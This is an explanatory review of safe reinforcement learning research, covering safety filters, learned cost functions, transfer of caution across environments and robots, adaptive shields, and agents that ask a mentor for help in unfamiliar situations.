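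*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter can separate safety from the task completely. The filter is built from the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. It lets through every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set, and replaces any other action with one that does. Its definition doesn't depend on the reward, so the same filter works for every task. An agent that trains with the filter never has a catastrophe, and if it learns the best policy for the filtered environment, it does as well as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, filtered agents had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

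This doesn't contradict Slutzky and colleagues. Their quadcopter student had to learn both to reach any target and to avoid the cubes on the way, using a single network. Because the cubes didn't move, one perfect filter would have worked for all 40 targets, and the student of the unsafe teacher could have steered. The quadcopter might sometimes have got stuck behind a cube, but it would not have entered one.

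Such a filter is hard to obtain. Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect one exists, that the agent starts in a safe state, and that the dynamics never change. The blockers that people have trained by hand are far from perfect. A filter is also specific to its layout, just as Slutzky and colleagues' students were specific to their tasks. If somebody moves the cubes, the old filter will keep the quadcopter out of the space they used to occupy and let it fly into them where they are now.

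## What should be carried over: a policy, a judgement of danger or a way of adapting?

How much teaching is saved in a new environment depends on whether the agent brings a judgement of which situations are dangerous, a policy that already acts cautiously, or a method of adjusting to unfamiliar dynamics. For example, a classifier that recognises cubes anywhere would still work after somebody moved them, unlike a filter built for one layout, but it couldn't fly the quadcopter. The experiments so far favour keeping the judgement of danger separate from the policy. One such judgement still worked on a different robot with no new labels, while a cautious policy failed badly when poles replaced walls.

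### Labels on imagined behaviour

A blocker learns from dangerous actions that the agent attempts, so somebody has to stand by and stop them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a person labels behaviour that has never happened.

The method starts with recordings from the environment, which can show random movements or safe demonstrations. A dynamics model, which is a network trained on these recordings, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The computer uses it to generate short sequences of imagined behaviour, and the person gives each step a reward. Further networks learn to predict these rewards and together form the reward model, which covers both the goal and the dangers. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent enters the real environment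 and plans by predicting where different courses of action would lead and following the one with the highest predicted reward.

ReQueST, described in DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour that are worth a person's time, because most imagined behaviour would teach the reward model very little. Some sequences lead to states where the reward model is most uncertain. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. Sequences with the lowest predicted reward show the person likely accidents, and the rest are as new as possible. ReQueST therefore looks for mistakes like the Road Runner blocker's misjudged corner before the agent acts.

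The main test took place on a flat square with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, afterwards. Agents that learned only from their real behaviour found the goal at once and stopped exploring, so they collected no labels for the trap. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem with the distant barriers in Space Invaders. The ReQueST agent had labels from imagined visits to the trap and never entered the real one.

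However, only the starting point had changed. The result shows that a judgement of danger can apply to places the agent has never visited, but not that the agent would recognise a trap somewhere else. In a second test, a racing game played from images, ReQueST kept the car off the grass better than earlier methods. This barely tested transfer, because training and testing used the same range of starting situations. In both tests, a program stood in for the person.

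### 170 hours of human work

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used feedback from real people. The agent collects up to three apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it sees in first person. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The agent's starting position, two of the apples and the colours change from episode to episode.

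Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to cover all of it and stay safe. They recorded about 10 million frames, or roughly 46 hours of play. Contractors then watched clips generated by the dynamics model and drew a curve over each one with the mouse. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random movements, and another 200 showed behaviour that the first reward model rated very high or very low. Rahtz and colleagues report that all 700 curves took ten hours to draw, but at their figure of 90 seconds per curve, the work would have taken more than 17 hours.

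To act, the agent simulates 128 random paths of 100 steps each, follows the best one for 50 steps and plans again. On average it ate two of the three apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them falls by the contractors while they made the recordings.

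The researchers also removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and repeated the procedure. The agent was about as safe as before. Its dynamics model had been trained without any examples of falls, but people had marked the ground near the edge of the drop as bad, and this kept the agent away.

This works only if the agent can see danger approaching. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor gets no such warning, because it is safe until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups, in the hope that it generalises to porcelain. They didn't test this transfer from low stakes to high stakes, but it would be very useful in a house, where breaking things to teach a robot is expensive.

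Reusing the human judgement from this experiment would save little, because the recordings took 160 of the 170 hours and the curves only ten. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 curves, while the dynamics model kept improving with more recordings. If the physics changed, the curves might still be useful, but people would probably have to make many of the recordings again. The curves also mix the attraction of apples with the danger of the edge, so a new task would need new curves even if the edge did not move.

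### One label for a whole episode

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, treat danger separately from the task. The designer supplies the reward, and the method learns only a cost function. An evaluator watches an episode or a shorter segment and marks it unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

The method gives every step the label of its segment, so harmless steps before a crash also count as unsafe. With enough segments, many of these errors cancel out. Suppose a particular action in a particular state occurs d_g times in safe segments and d_b times in unsafe ones. The method's best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

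p = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

and the cost function treats it as dangerous if p is below one half. Crossing open floor might occur 30 times in safe segments and 10 times in unsafe ones, which gives 0.75. Touching a wall never occurs in a safe segment, so it gets zero. Heading towards a wall might occur 5 times in safe segments and 20 times in unsafe ones. That gives 0.2, so the cost function forbids it even when there is still time to turn.

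With correct labels and enough data, the method can mistake a safe step for a dangerous one, but it won't miss a dangerous one. The proof covers only steps that occur in the labelled data. For other steps, the network has to extrapolate, and it could classify a dangerous step as safe.

To save labels, the evaluator sees only episodes that contain enough new states. This selection resembles the counts in PARENTING, except that similar states share a count. In the Circle task, where a robot drives in circles between two boundaries, about 890 episodes needed one label each. At eight seconds per label, the rate in Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving study, a person would need about two hours to label them.

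The Goal task required far more work from the evaluator. The robot touches the small obstacles so briefly that one label for a whole episode gives little information, so the evaluator labelled every step. About 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps require 7.9 million labels. At a tenth of a second per label, a person would need more than 200 hours, unless they could mark long safe stretches at once. A script supplied the labels in all of these experiments, and Chirra and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

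They then reused the cost functions, learned from labels collected while training Point, a simple robot that is easy to control, to train Doggo, a four-legged robot. Doggo learned each task from scratch with no new labels. In Circle, it crossed the boundaries on 0.18% of steps with the reused cost function and on 0.63% with the true one. In Goal, its average cost per episode was 37.3 with the reused function and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. With the reused functions, its returns were 26% lower in Circle and 17% lower in Goal, as one would expect from a cost function that overestimates danger.

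The evidence is thin, because each figure is an average of only three runs and Doggo was bad at both tasks. Its return in Goal was 1.45 at best, compared with about 26 for Point. A more capable four-legged robot would get into different situations and might expose errors in the reused function that Doggo didn't. Doggo also had to learn by trial and error, so reusing the function reduced the labelling needed but didn't prevent accidents during training.

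### Judging states or judging actions

Chirra and colleagues made the transfer possible by leaving the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs and including only information about the surroundings, such as the direction and distance of obstacles. The judgement that touching a particular obstacle is bad holds for both a robot with wheels and one with legs.

Saunders and colleagues' blocker also worked for several agents, but it judged actions, and those agents all moved the same paddle. Whether an action is safe depends on the dynamics. A robot that brakes one metre from a staircase may stop in time on carpet but slide over the edge on a wet floor, so a blocker trained on carpet would allow unsafe actions on the wet floor. Judging states instead avoids part of this problem, because ending up at the bottom of the stairs is bad on any floor, but it requires a separate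 way to predict which actions lead there.

Hiding the speed also removes information needed to judge danger. An obstacle half a metre away is harmless to a slow robot but dangerous to a fast one, and a function that isn't given the speed has to treat both cases the same. In several of the researchers' other tasks, moving too fast is itself the danger, which such a function couldn't represent at all.

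### A guide trained only on cost

A cautious policy specifies which actions to take, so the agent can use it immediately. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train such a policy, called the guide, in a simulator where accidents do no harm. The guide has no task, but it must keep unsafe contacts within a limit. It is also rewarded for exploring, because a guide that stood still would be safe but would teach nothing.

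The guide then protects a second policy, the student, while the student learns a real task. The student starts each episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also has an incentive to imitate the guide, because its reward becomes

r + β log π_guide(a)

where r is the task reward, π_guide(a) is the probability that the guide would choose action a, and β is the adjustable price on cost. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. The logarithms are −0.7 and −4.6, so with β = 1 the second action has to earn 3.9 more in task reward to be worthwhile. With β = 0.1 it has to earn only 0.39 more. The student therefore mostly copies the guide while it is unsafe, and the task matters more as the price falls.

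Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach a goal among hazards. The hardest version had eight hazards and placed everything at random in each episode. Over ten runs per method, only two methods stayed within the cost limit throughout training: the guide with this switching rule, and a method that relied on an expert policy that had already learned the target task. When the researchers instead handed over from guide to student gradually, on a fixed schedule, the agent broke the limit in the two harder versions.

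Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest form of transfer, in which a single policy learns to explore safely and then continues training on the task. This gave no safety benefit and sometimes did harm, even though the policy could already observe the goal during the first stage. They suspect that a trained policy has difficulty adapting to a new reward. Their guide stays cautious because they do not retrain it.

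The switching rule has an obvious weakness because the guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. This is acceptable when the limit allows a few minor collisions per episode, but not when the first mistake could cause serious injury, as with a toddler at the top of the stairs.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the target task, under three assumptions. The robot must have the same possible actions in both, and the target's cost limit must be at least as high as the simulator's. Most importantly, the simulator may leave out details such as the position of the goal only if this makes no difference to the expected cost of any action under any policy. A more slippery floor or a new hazard would break this assumption. The guarantee therefore covers a new task in a familiar environment. Slutzky and colleagues found that safety transferred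 poorly in that case, but Yang and colleagues' guide never learned a task, so its safe behaviour can't be tied to one.

An earlier version of the work, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proposes two measures of the benefit. The first, the "safety jump-start", is how much closer the agent's cost is to the limit in the first episodes than that of an agent starting from scratch. The second is how many fewer interactions the agent needs to become safe. Neither includes the effort of training the guide. Yang and colleagues argue that this effort becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows, but this is true only if the same guide is good enough for all of them.

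### From walls to people

Continuing to train a cautious policy didn't help Yang and colleagues' agents, but it worked in Knight and Achiam's (2020) *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where the task stayed the same and the obstacles changed. The researchers trained robots with 50-by-50-pixel depth cameras to move down a long hallway without touching the walls in their way. They then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people whose movements followed recordings of human motion.

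The table compares robots that trained from scratch in the new hallway with robots that had trained only among walls. The cost limit is equivalent to 10 per full-length episode.

| Robot and new obstacles | Return, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Return, trained among walls | Cost, trained among walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
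| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

In three of the four cases, robots that had never encountered the new obstacles stayed within the limit. Among people, Point even had a lower cost than a Point trained there. During further training in the new hallway, the transferred Doggo built up far less cost than a Doggo that started from scratch.

The exception is Point in the hallway with poles, which had a cost of 1,000 in an episode of at most 1,000 steps. If each step in contact adds 1 to the cost, the robot was touching a pole at almost every step. Knight and Achiam mention that a robot that has never seen round objects can get stuck between poles, but they don't discuss this result. Poles look like an easier change than moving people, so a designer who judged the two hallways by how hard they looked would have expected the failure in the one with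 moving people.

Differences in scoring may explain part of this. The simulated people could fall on the robot, so it was penalised only for its first contact with each person. A robot that leaned on somebody for the rest of the episode would be penalised once, whereas one that leaned on a pole would be penalised repeatedly. The low penalties among people therefore don't rule out the behaviour seen with the poles.

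The researchers attribute their success mostly to the similarity between the hallways. The rule was always to avoid touching obstacles, and only the consequences of breaking it became more serious. This is the most favourable case for moving from low to high stakes, because the robot can practise the right rule where mistakes do little harm. Practice among walls wouldn't teach it a different rule, such as keeping further away from a person carrying hot soup.

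The robots also received their latest reward and cost as inputs, and were much less safe without them. They learned to step back after a collision. Knight and Achiam therefore transferred, in part, a way of reacting to costs in the new environment.

### Caution that fades with experience

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method that carries over knowledge of how much environments can differ. The paper compares this to driving an unfamiliar hire car, which people do slowly at first because they don't know how wide it is or how sharply it brakes.

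CARL first trains a group of networks in many simulated environments in which a hidden property varies, such as the width of a car. The networks learn to predict the next state and whether it is catastrophic, but they don't receive the hidden property. Their predictions therefore spread over what cars of different widths would do. In the new environment, the agent scores each plan A as

R(A) − λ g(A)

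where R(A) is the predicted reward and λ is a weight that sets the level of caution. The risk g(A) adds up, over the steps of the plan, the share of networks that predict a catastrophe.

Suppose there are five networks and λ is 5. A tight turn has a predicted reward of 10, but two networks predict a collision at the second step and four predict one at the third. Its risk is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so its score is 10 − 5 × 1.2 = 4. A wide turn has a predicted reward of 7, but one network predicts a collision, at one step, so its score is 7 − 5 × 0.2 = 6 and the agent takes it. The agent then adds the outcome to its data and trains the dynamics model further. As the predictions become more certain, the agent can drive less cautiously.

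Zhang and colleagues trained CARL on car widths between 0.05 and 0.1 and tested it on widths of up to 0.2. At 0.2, the other methods hit the edge of the road on nearly every attempt. CARL hit it much less often, kept improving over ten attempts and was the only method to complete the turn. In another test, a simulated running robot had to run with a disabled front foot after training with other joints disabled. CARL reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. An agent with the same kind of model but no extra caution reached about 1,200.

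On car widths and pole lengths from the training range, where caution wasn't needed, CARL did slightly worse than the version without caution. In the task where a cart balances a pole, training covered lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed on every attempt, although CARL kept the pole up for longer.

These results depend on labels that mark each state in the training environments as safe or catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without such labels, which judges each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. This version scored only 750 on the running robot, well below the method with no extra caution. In a task with a robot hand, it dropped balls more often than CARL with labels. Knowing that an environment is unfamiliar is much less useful if the agent doesn't know which outcomes to avoid.

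### Shields that estimate friction and mass

The diabetes shield adapted its forecasts to each patient without retraining the policy. Its lead researcher had already used a similar approach for robots. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction without telling the agent their values. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum

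ŝ = b₁ g₁(s, a) + b₂ g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

where each g is a network trained beforehand on a million recorded steps, and the weights b come from the robot's latest movements. If one network described motion on ice and another described motion on carpet, a polished floor might get weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The real networks needn't have such a simple meaning. Finding the weights is a small least-squares calculation, so the shield can repeat it while the robot moves. The policy receives the weights as well.

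When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield draws several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It then subtracts a margin from each predicted distance to the hazard. The margin is twice a bound on the prediction error, which depends on how wrong recent predictions were. Suppose the predicted distance for an action is 0.10. With a typical bound of 0.03, the result is 0.04 and the action passes. If the floor changes and the bound rises to 0.06, the result is −0.02 and the shield rejects the same action. The shield therefore becomes stricter when its model fits badly, even before it has found better weights.

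If no candidate passes, the shield picks the least bad one. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average rate of violations is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is how often the prediction error exceeds its bound, and ε reflects how often the shield can't select a safe action. They set δ to 2%. With ε at 5%, the limit is 6.9% of steps. Even with ε at zero, the theorem permits 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps.

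In training, the hidden values lay between 0.3 and 1.7. For the test, the researchers drew them from the ranges 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a change to the training objective that discourages risky actions. Across four tasks and two robots, this combination balanced reward and violations better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden values. Each result comes from three trained policies. The robot was close enough to a hazard to need the full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. In one typical task, an episode took 5.1 seconds to run instead of 3.9.

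Because the shield measures distance to known hazards, its logic remains valid on any floor. But the designers had to define what counts as a hazard and give the shield each hazard's position. The shield doesn't protect against objects missing from that definition, however well it estimates friction.

### Adapting from a record of past costs

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy that adapts to its current environment without any change to the network's weights. The network takes as input a growing record of what the agent has done there and the rewards and costs that followed. It learned to use such records during earlier training on many related tasks, so its behaviour can improve as the record grows. The designer can also set a budget for cost, and the agent acts more carefully when the budget is smaller.

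The collisions that made Knight and Achiam's robots step back are a simple example of the same process. The agent learns about a danger partly by experiencing it, so the approach suits scrapes and bumps but not accidents that must never happen even once. It also needs a person or device to report each unsafe event. A simulator does this with a line of code. In a kitchen, a contact sensor can register a bump, but it can't detect that the robot has left a knife within a child's reach.

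### What has to stay the same

A judgement of danger carries over only if the dangers stay the same and remain recognisable. The floor, the robot and even the task can change, as long as the judgement is about states and doesn't include the goal. Chirra and colleagues' result with Doggo is modest evidence that such a judgement can carry over to a different robot body. When there is a new kind of danger, such as the first gas hob a robot encounters, a person has to supply new labels.

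A cautious policy makes stronger assumptions because it stores the judgement of danger together with the movements that once kept the robot safe, and it can fail if either no longer applies. However, it can act immediately, without a dynamics model or a person. It is a reasonable choice for a manufacturer that sells one robot for many chores in similar rooms, but a poor one if the next model has a different gripper.

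An adaptive method tolerates changes in the dynamics, but someone must still specify what counts as harm. CARL needed labelled catastrophes in its simulators, and the adaptive shield needed a formula for distance. A method that learns from harm in the new environment needs that harm labelled as it occurs, and if a person does the labelling, they must watch every step. A home robot would then need a period of watching like the 4.4 hours in Pong in every home, and its ability to adapt would save very little supervision.

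A learned cost function could take over this job. People would label episodes once, and the function would supply the costs in each new home while the robot adjusted to the floor. None of these experiments tested this combination with human labels. CARL comes closest, but its labels came from simulators. The hours recorded in Rahtz and colleagues' study suggest that if a robot could learn a new arena's physics from its own cautious movements, people could avoid repeating most of the 160 hours of recordings, not just the ten hours of curves.

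The combination would still be vulnerable to new dangers. A cost function trained in kitchens without gas may assign no cost to reaching across an open flame. The robot would then become less cautious around the flame as its predictions of its own movements improved.

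## Can an agent tell when its training no longer applies and ask for help?

So far, agents can only partly tell when their training no longer applies and ask for help. An agent that recognised unfamiliar situations could act alone where its training still applies and call a person for the rest, such as the first time it encounters a gas hob. This would save human time, but it works only if the agent asks at the right moments. In a direct test, agents that asked when they were unsure did worse than agents that asked at random. Two proofs show that a cautious agent can need a person less and less often, but one assumes a measure of similarity that learned networks may not provide, and the other describes an agent that no computer can run.

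PARENTING agents decide when to ask for help by counting how often they have already asked in the same surroundings, and Kenton and colleagues' ensembles raise an alarm based partly on disagreement among their members. An agent that has learned the wrong goal is a harder case, because it can be confident and wrong.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the end wall instead of to the coin. They put it in 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained in such levels, stood in for the human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose the first agent's action for one step. A run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

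The researchers plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, so that they could compare methods that used the same amount of help. They didn't put a figure on the value of a supervisor's time, because it varies so much.

They first tried five signals based on the agent's action probabilities. With one, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action is below a threshold, and with another, when the probabilities are spread too evenly. The agent did better with each of the five than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no signal was significantly better than the others.

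But the agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. It asked mostly at the end wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already run past the coin. This delay is only a nuisance in a game, but if a robot asks for help after dropping a pan of hot oil, the help comes too late to prevent the spill.

The agent also seems to have hardly registered that the coin had moved. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the training levels, and a threshold that flagged 20% of steps there flagged close to 20% in the new levels too. The share should have risen if the moved coin had made the agent much less sure of its actions.

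The researchers then used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector whose network learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible. An observation that lands far from the centre counts as unusual. One version received the screen image, and the other received the activity in the second-to-last layer of the agent's own network. Both did better than the five confidence signals, though the screen-image version only barely did. The coin covers very few pixels, so moving it may change the image less than a new background does.

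Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five confidence signals and did about as well as the novelty detectors.

### Why random questions did so well

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many of them came early. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of asking at least once in any ten steps, so it will probably get some guidance before it passes the coin.

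Asking for help at random works in a game where help at any of several moments is enough. It would fail if a single step were fatal, because the agent would ask before stepping into lava only one time in ten. Trinh and colleagues' result shows that the more sophisticated signals used the supervisor's time no better than asking at random would have. But they measured how often the agent reached the coin, so we can't conclude that asking at random prevents catastrophes.

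Much better timing was possible. The researchers trained two more networks in the new levels to decide at each step which of the two agents should act. Both networks did far better than every other method, and even better than the second agent playing alone. This isn't a practical method, though, since it requires training in the new environment with the supervisor present.

The network that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other network, which received only the first agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were and a good jump mattered.

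Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent never had to detect the coin to earn rewards in training. If they are right, no alarm that relies only on that internal state can respond to a misplaced coin. A household robot could likewise fail to represent a gas flame if its training never required it to notice one.

The ledge strategy complicates this explanation because it worked very well without any information about the coin. An agent therefore doesn't have to recognise what has changed to ask for help at useful moments. But the network found this strategy only by practising in the new levels.

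### Choosing a rule in advance

Someone has to choose the threshold at which an agent asks for help, usually before the agent enters the new environment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 19 environments: three gridworlds, 11 Procgen games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. It calls the collection YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses the name YRC-0 for the case in which the agent can't practise with the expert before the test.

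Here help has a price. On each step where the expert acts, the reward falls by

α × R̄

where R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone in the new environment, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. With α = 0.5, each step of help costs 0.05. An agent that leaves everything to the expert then scores 5, while one that earns the same 10 with only 20 steps of help scores 9. The benchmark combines the results for several values of α, since users differ in how much they value an expert's time. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation for a software package for such experiments, adds a charge each time control changes hands. This is realistic for people, who need a moment to understand what the robot is doing.

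Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold through a trial run in the training environments. The fully trained agent acts as the expert, and it works with a weaker version of itself that acts as the agent needing help. They make the weaker version by halving the training or, for the robot arm, by using 10 demonstrations instead of 100. In the real test, they use the threshold that scored best in the trial run.

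The rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new environment, because the weaker version has to do about equally badly in the familiar one. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weaker version, and they had seen the rehearsal work poorly in many of these. The results from the remaining 19 environments therefore make the rehearsal look better than it would if all the environments were included.

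None of the 23 methods came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again did surprisingly well. Confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly games and robot-arm tasks, although Deep SVDD had done better in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun test. A designer therefore can't assume that a signal that worked in one environment will work in another.

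To find the main weakness, the researchers tried choosing the threshold in the new environment instead of the rehearsal. This improved results very little, except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the threshold with a network trained in the new environment improved results substantially in 10 environments. In a box-packing task, for example, the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the worst of these networks scored 0.83. The rehearsal usually produced a good threshold, but a threshold on a single number is too crude a rule for many environments.

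Simple rules came close to the best possible result in three environments. One was LavaGap, a gridworld with a deadly strip of lava, where the test grid was larger than the training grid. Danesh and colleagues attribute the LavaGap result to the lava, which creates a clear boundary between moves the agent is confident about and moves it isn't. An agent must detect lava to do well in LavaGap, whereas the CoinRun agent could ignore the coin. Agents may therefore be better at recognising when they are unsure about dangers they met in training than at noticing something that never mattered there.

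### When a person can actually help

All of these experts were programs that played well and answered at once. A real person may be busy, or may not know what the robot should do, so asking for help in an unfamiliar situation isn't always worthwhile.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask for help when it was likely to make a difference. The robot learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make if a person intervened. Twenty people each supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its photographs of objects. In one session the robot never asked for help, and in another a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot barely moved or explored nothing new.

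The trained robot sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule, and explored 14% more ground. Its alerts led to an intervention and further progress 63% of the time, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. Participants reported the lowest workload with the trained robot. The policy had trained only in simulation, so this is encouraging evidence of transfer. But the problem was getting stuck, which is harmless and easy to detect afterwards, and a robot that has to ask for help before it does damage needs an earlier signal.

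Consulting an expert can even make an agent worse. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods that consult an existing controller, such as a hand-designed gait, during training. When the controller was about as good as what an agent could learn alone, one of the methods did worse than learning without it.

### A guarantee when mistakes are permanent

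Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, since the only way to find out is to try. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use this example to explain why an agent needs a mentor who can show it what to do.

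Their algorithm keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it asked the mentor for help, along with the mentor's action in each. At every step, a default learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the listed state nearest to its current one in which the mentor took that action. If the two states are within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the current state and that action to the list.

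A PARENTING agent gradually stops asking for help in familiar surroundings, whatever it is about to do. Under Plaut and colleagues' rule, the agent compares actions as well as states, so a robot that has often stood at the hob, where the mentor always stepped back, still has to ask before it reaches across it.

The agent also asks at random on a fraction of all steps, which keeps the default algorithm accurate. For a run of T steps, in which n numbers describe each state, the researchers set

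ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and random share = T^(−1/(2n+2))

For a million steps in two dimensions, ε is 10^(−6/3) = 0.01. In ten dimensions it is 10^(−6/11), or about 0.28. If each of the ten numbers runs from 0 to 1, two states can count as similar even when one of the numbers differs by more than a quarter of its range. A stricter threshold would require far too many questions. Cells 0.01 wide divide a square into 10,000 parts, but a ten-dimensional cube into 10²⁰. Cells 0.28 wide divide the ten-dimensional cube into about 285,000 parts.

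The proof assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. This means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from one state in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between the states, where L is a constant. A wrong action in a familiar state therefore adds at most L × ε to the risk. In the simplest case, the theory allows an average of ten such mistakes in a million steps when there are two dimensions, and about two mistakes when there are ten. The table shows what this means if L is 1 and each answer takes 0.8 seconds, as in Pong.

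| One million steps | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that counts as similar | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Share of steps with a random question | 10% | 53% |
| Human time for the random questions | 22 hours | 119 hours |
| Limit on the total added risk of catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Answering questions about unfamiliar states takes additional time. In ten dimensions, the person saves less than half of the 222 hours it would take to watch every step, and the guarantee is still very weak.

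Both the share of questions and the added risk shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. Over T steps in n dimensions, the total number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from factors that don't depend on T. But in two dimensions the random share falls to 1% only after a trillion steps, and in ten dimensions it takes 10²² steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is slight in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

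They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor has to be available throughout. It doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

### Making novelty unattractive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that needs no measure of distance. The agent considers every computable explanation of its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers have it treat a reward of −L as possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain only a little from a new strategy, which it thinks could lead to −L.

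Suppose the agent gives probability p to the possibility that every reward from now on will be −L. The most it can then expect, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. This must happen by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999.

An event counts as novel if a short program could detect the moment it happens from the history so far. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor has. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the program's length. The mentor only needs to know a safe action, whereas a person training a blocker has to recognise every catastrophe.

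On average, the number of these safety takeovers over the agent's lifetime stays below a fixed limit. The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its strategies. At step t, such a period begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. These periods become rarer over time, but the mentor's share of control falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, the periods begin with a probability of 1% and last about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, its share is about 4%.

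No computer can run this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't tested an approximation. The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike. It can't be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities, and it may hand over control when it meets something new but harmless.

### When similar states need different actions

The CoinRun result shows how Plaut and colleagues' assumption could fail in practice. Suppose an agent measures distance using its internal features, and those features don't represent the coin. Two states that differ only in the coin's position would then be almost zero distance apart, even though the right actions differ. L times that distance would also be close to zero for any reasonable L, so the assumption would fail if the difference affected safety. The agent would treat the new state as familiar and continue without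 asking for help.

A robot that asks for help when its camera images differ enough from those in training may still miss a danger. A flame on a hob may change fewer pixels than new wallpaper, so the robot could ask about the wallpaper and ignore the flame.

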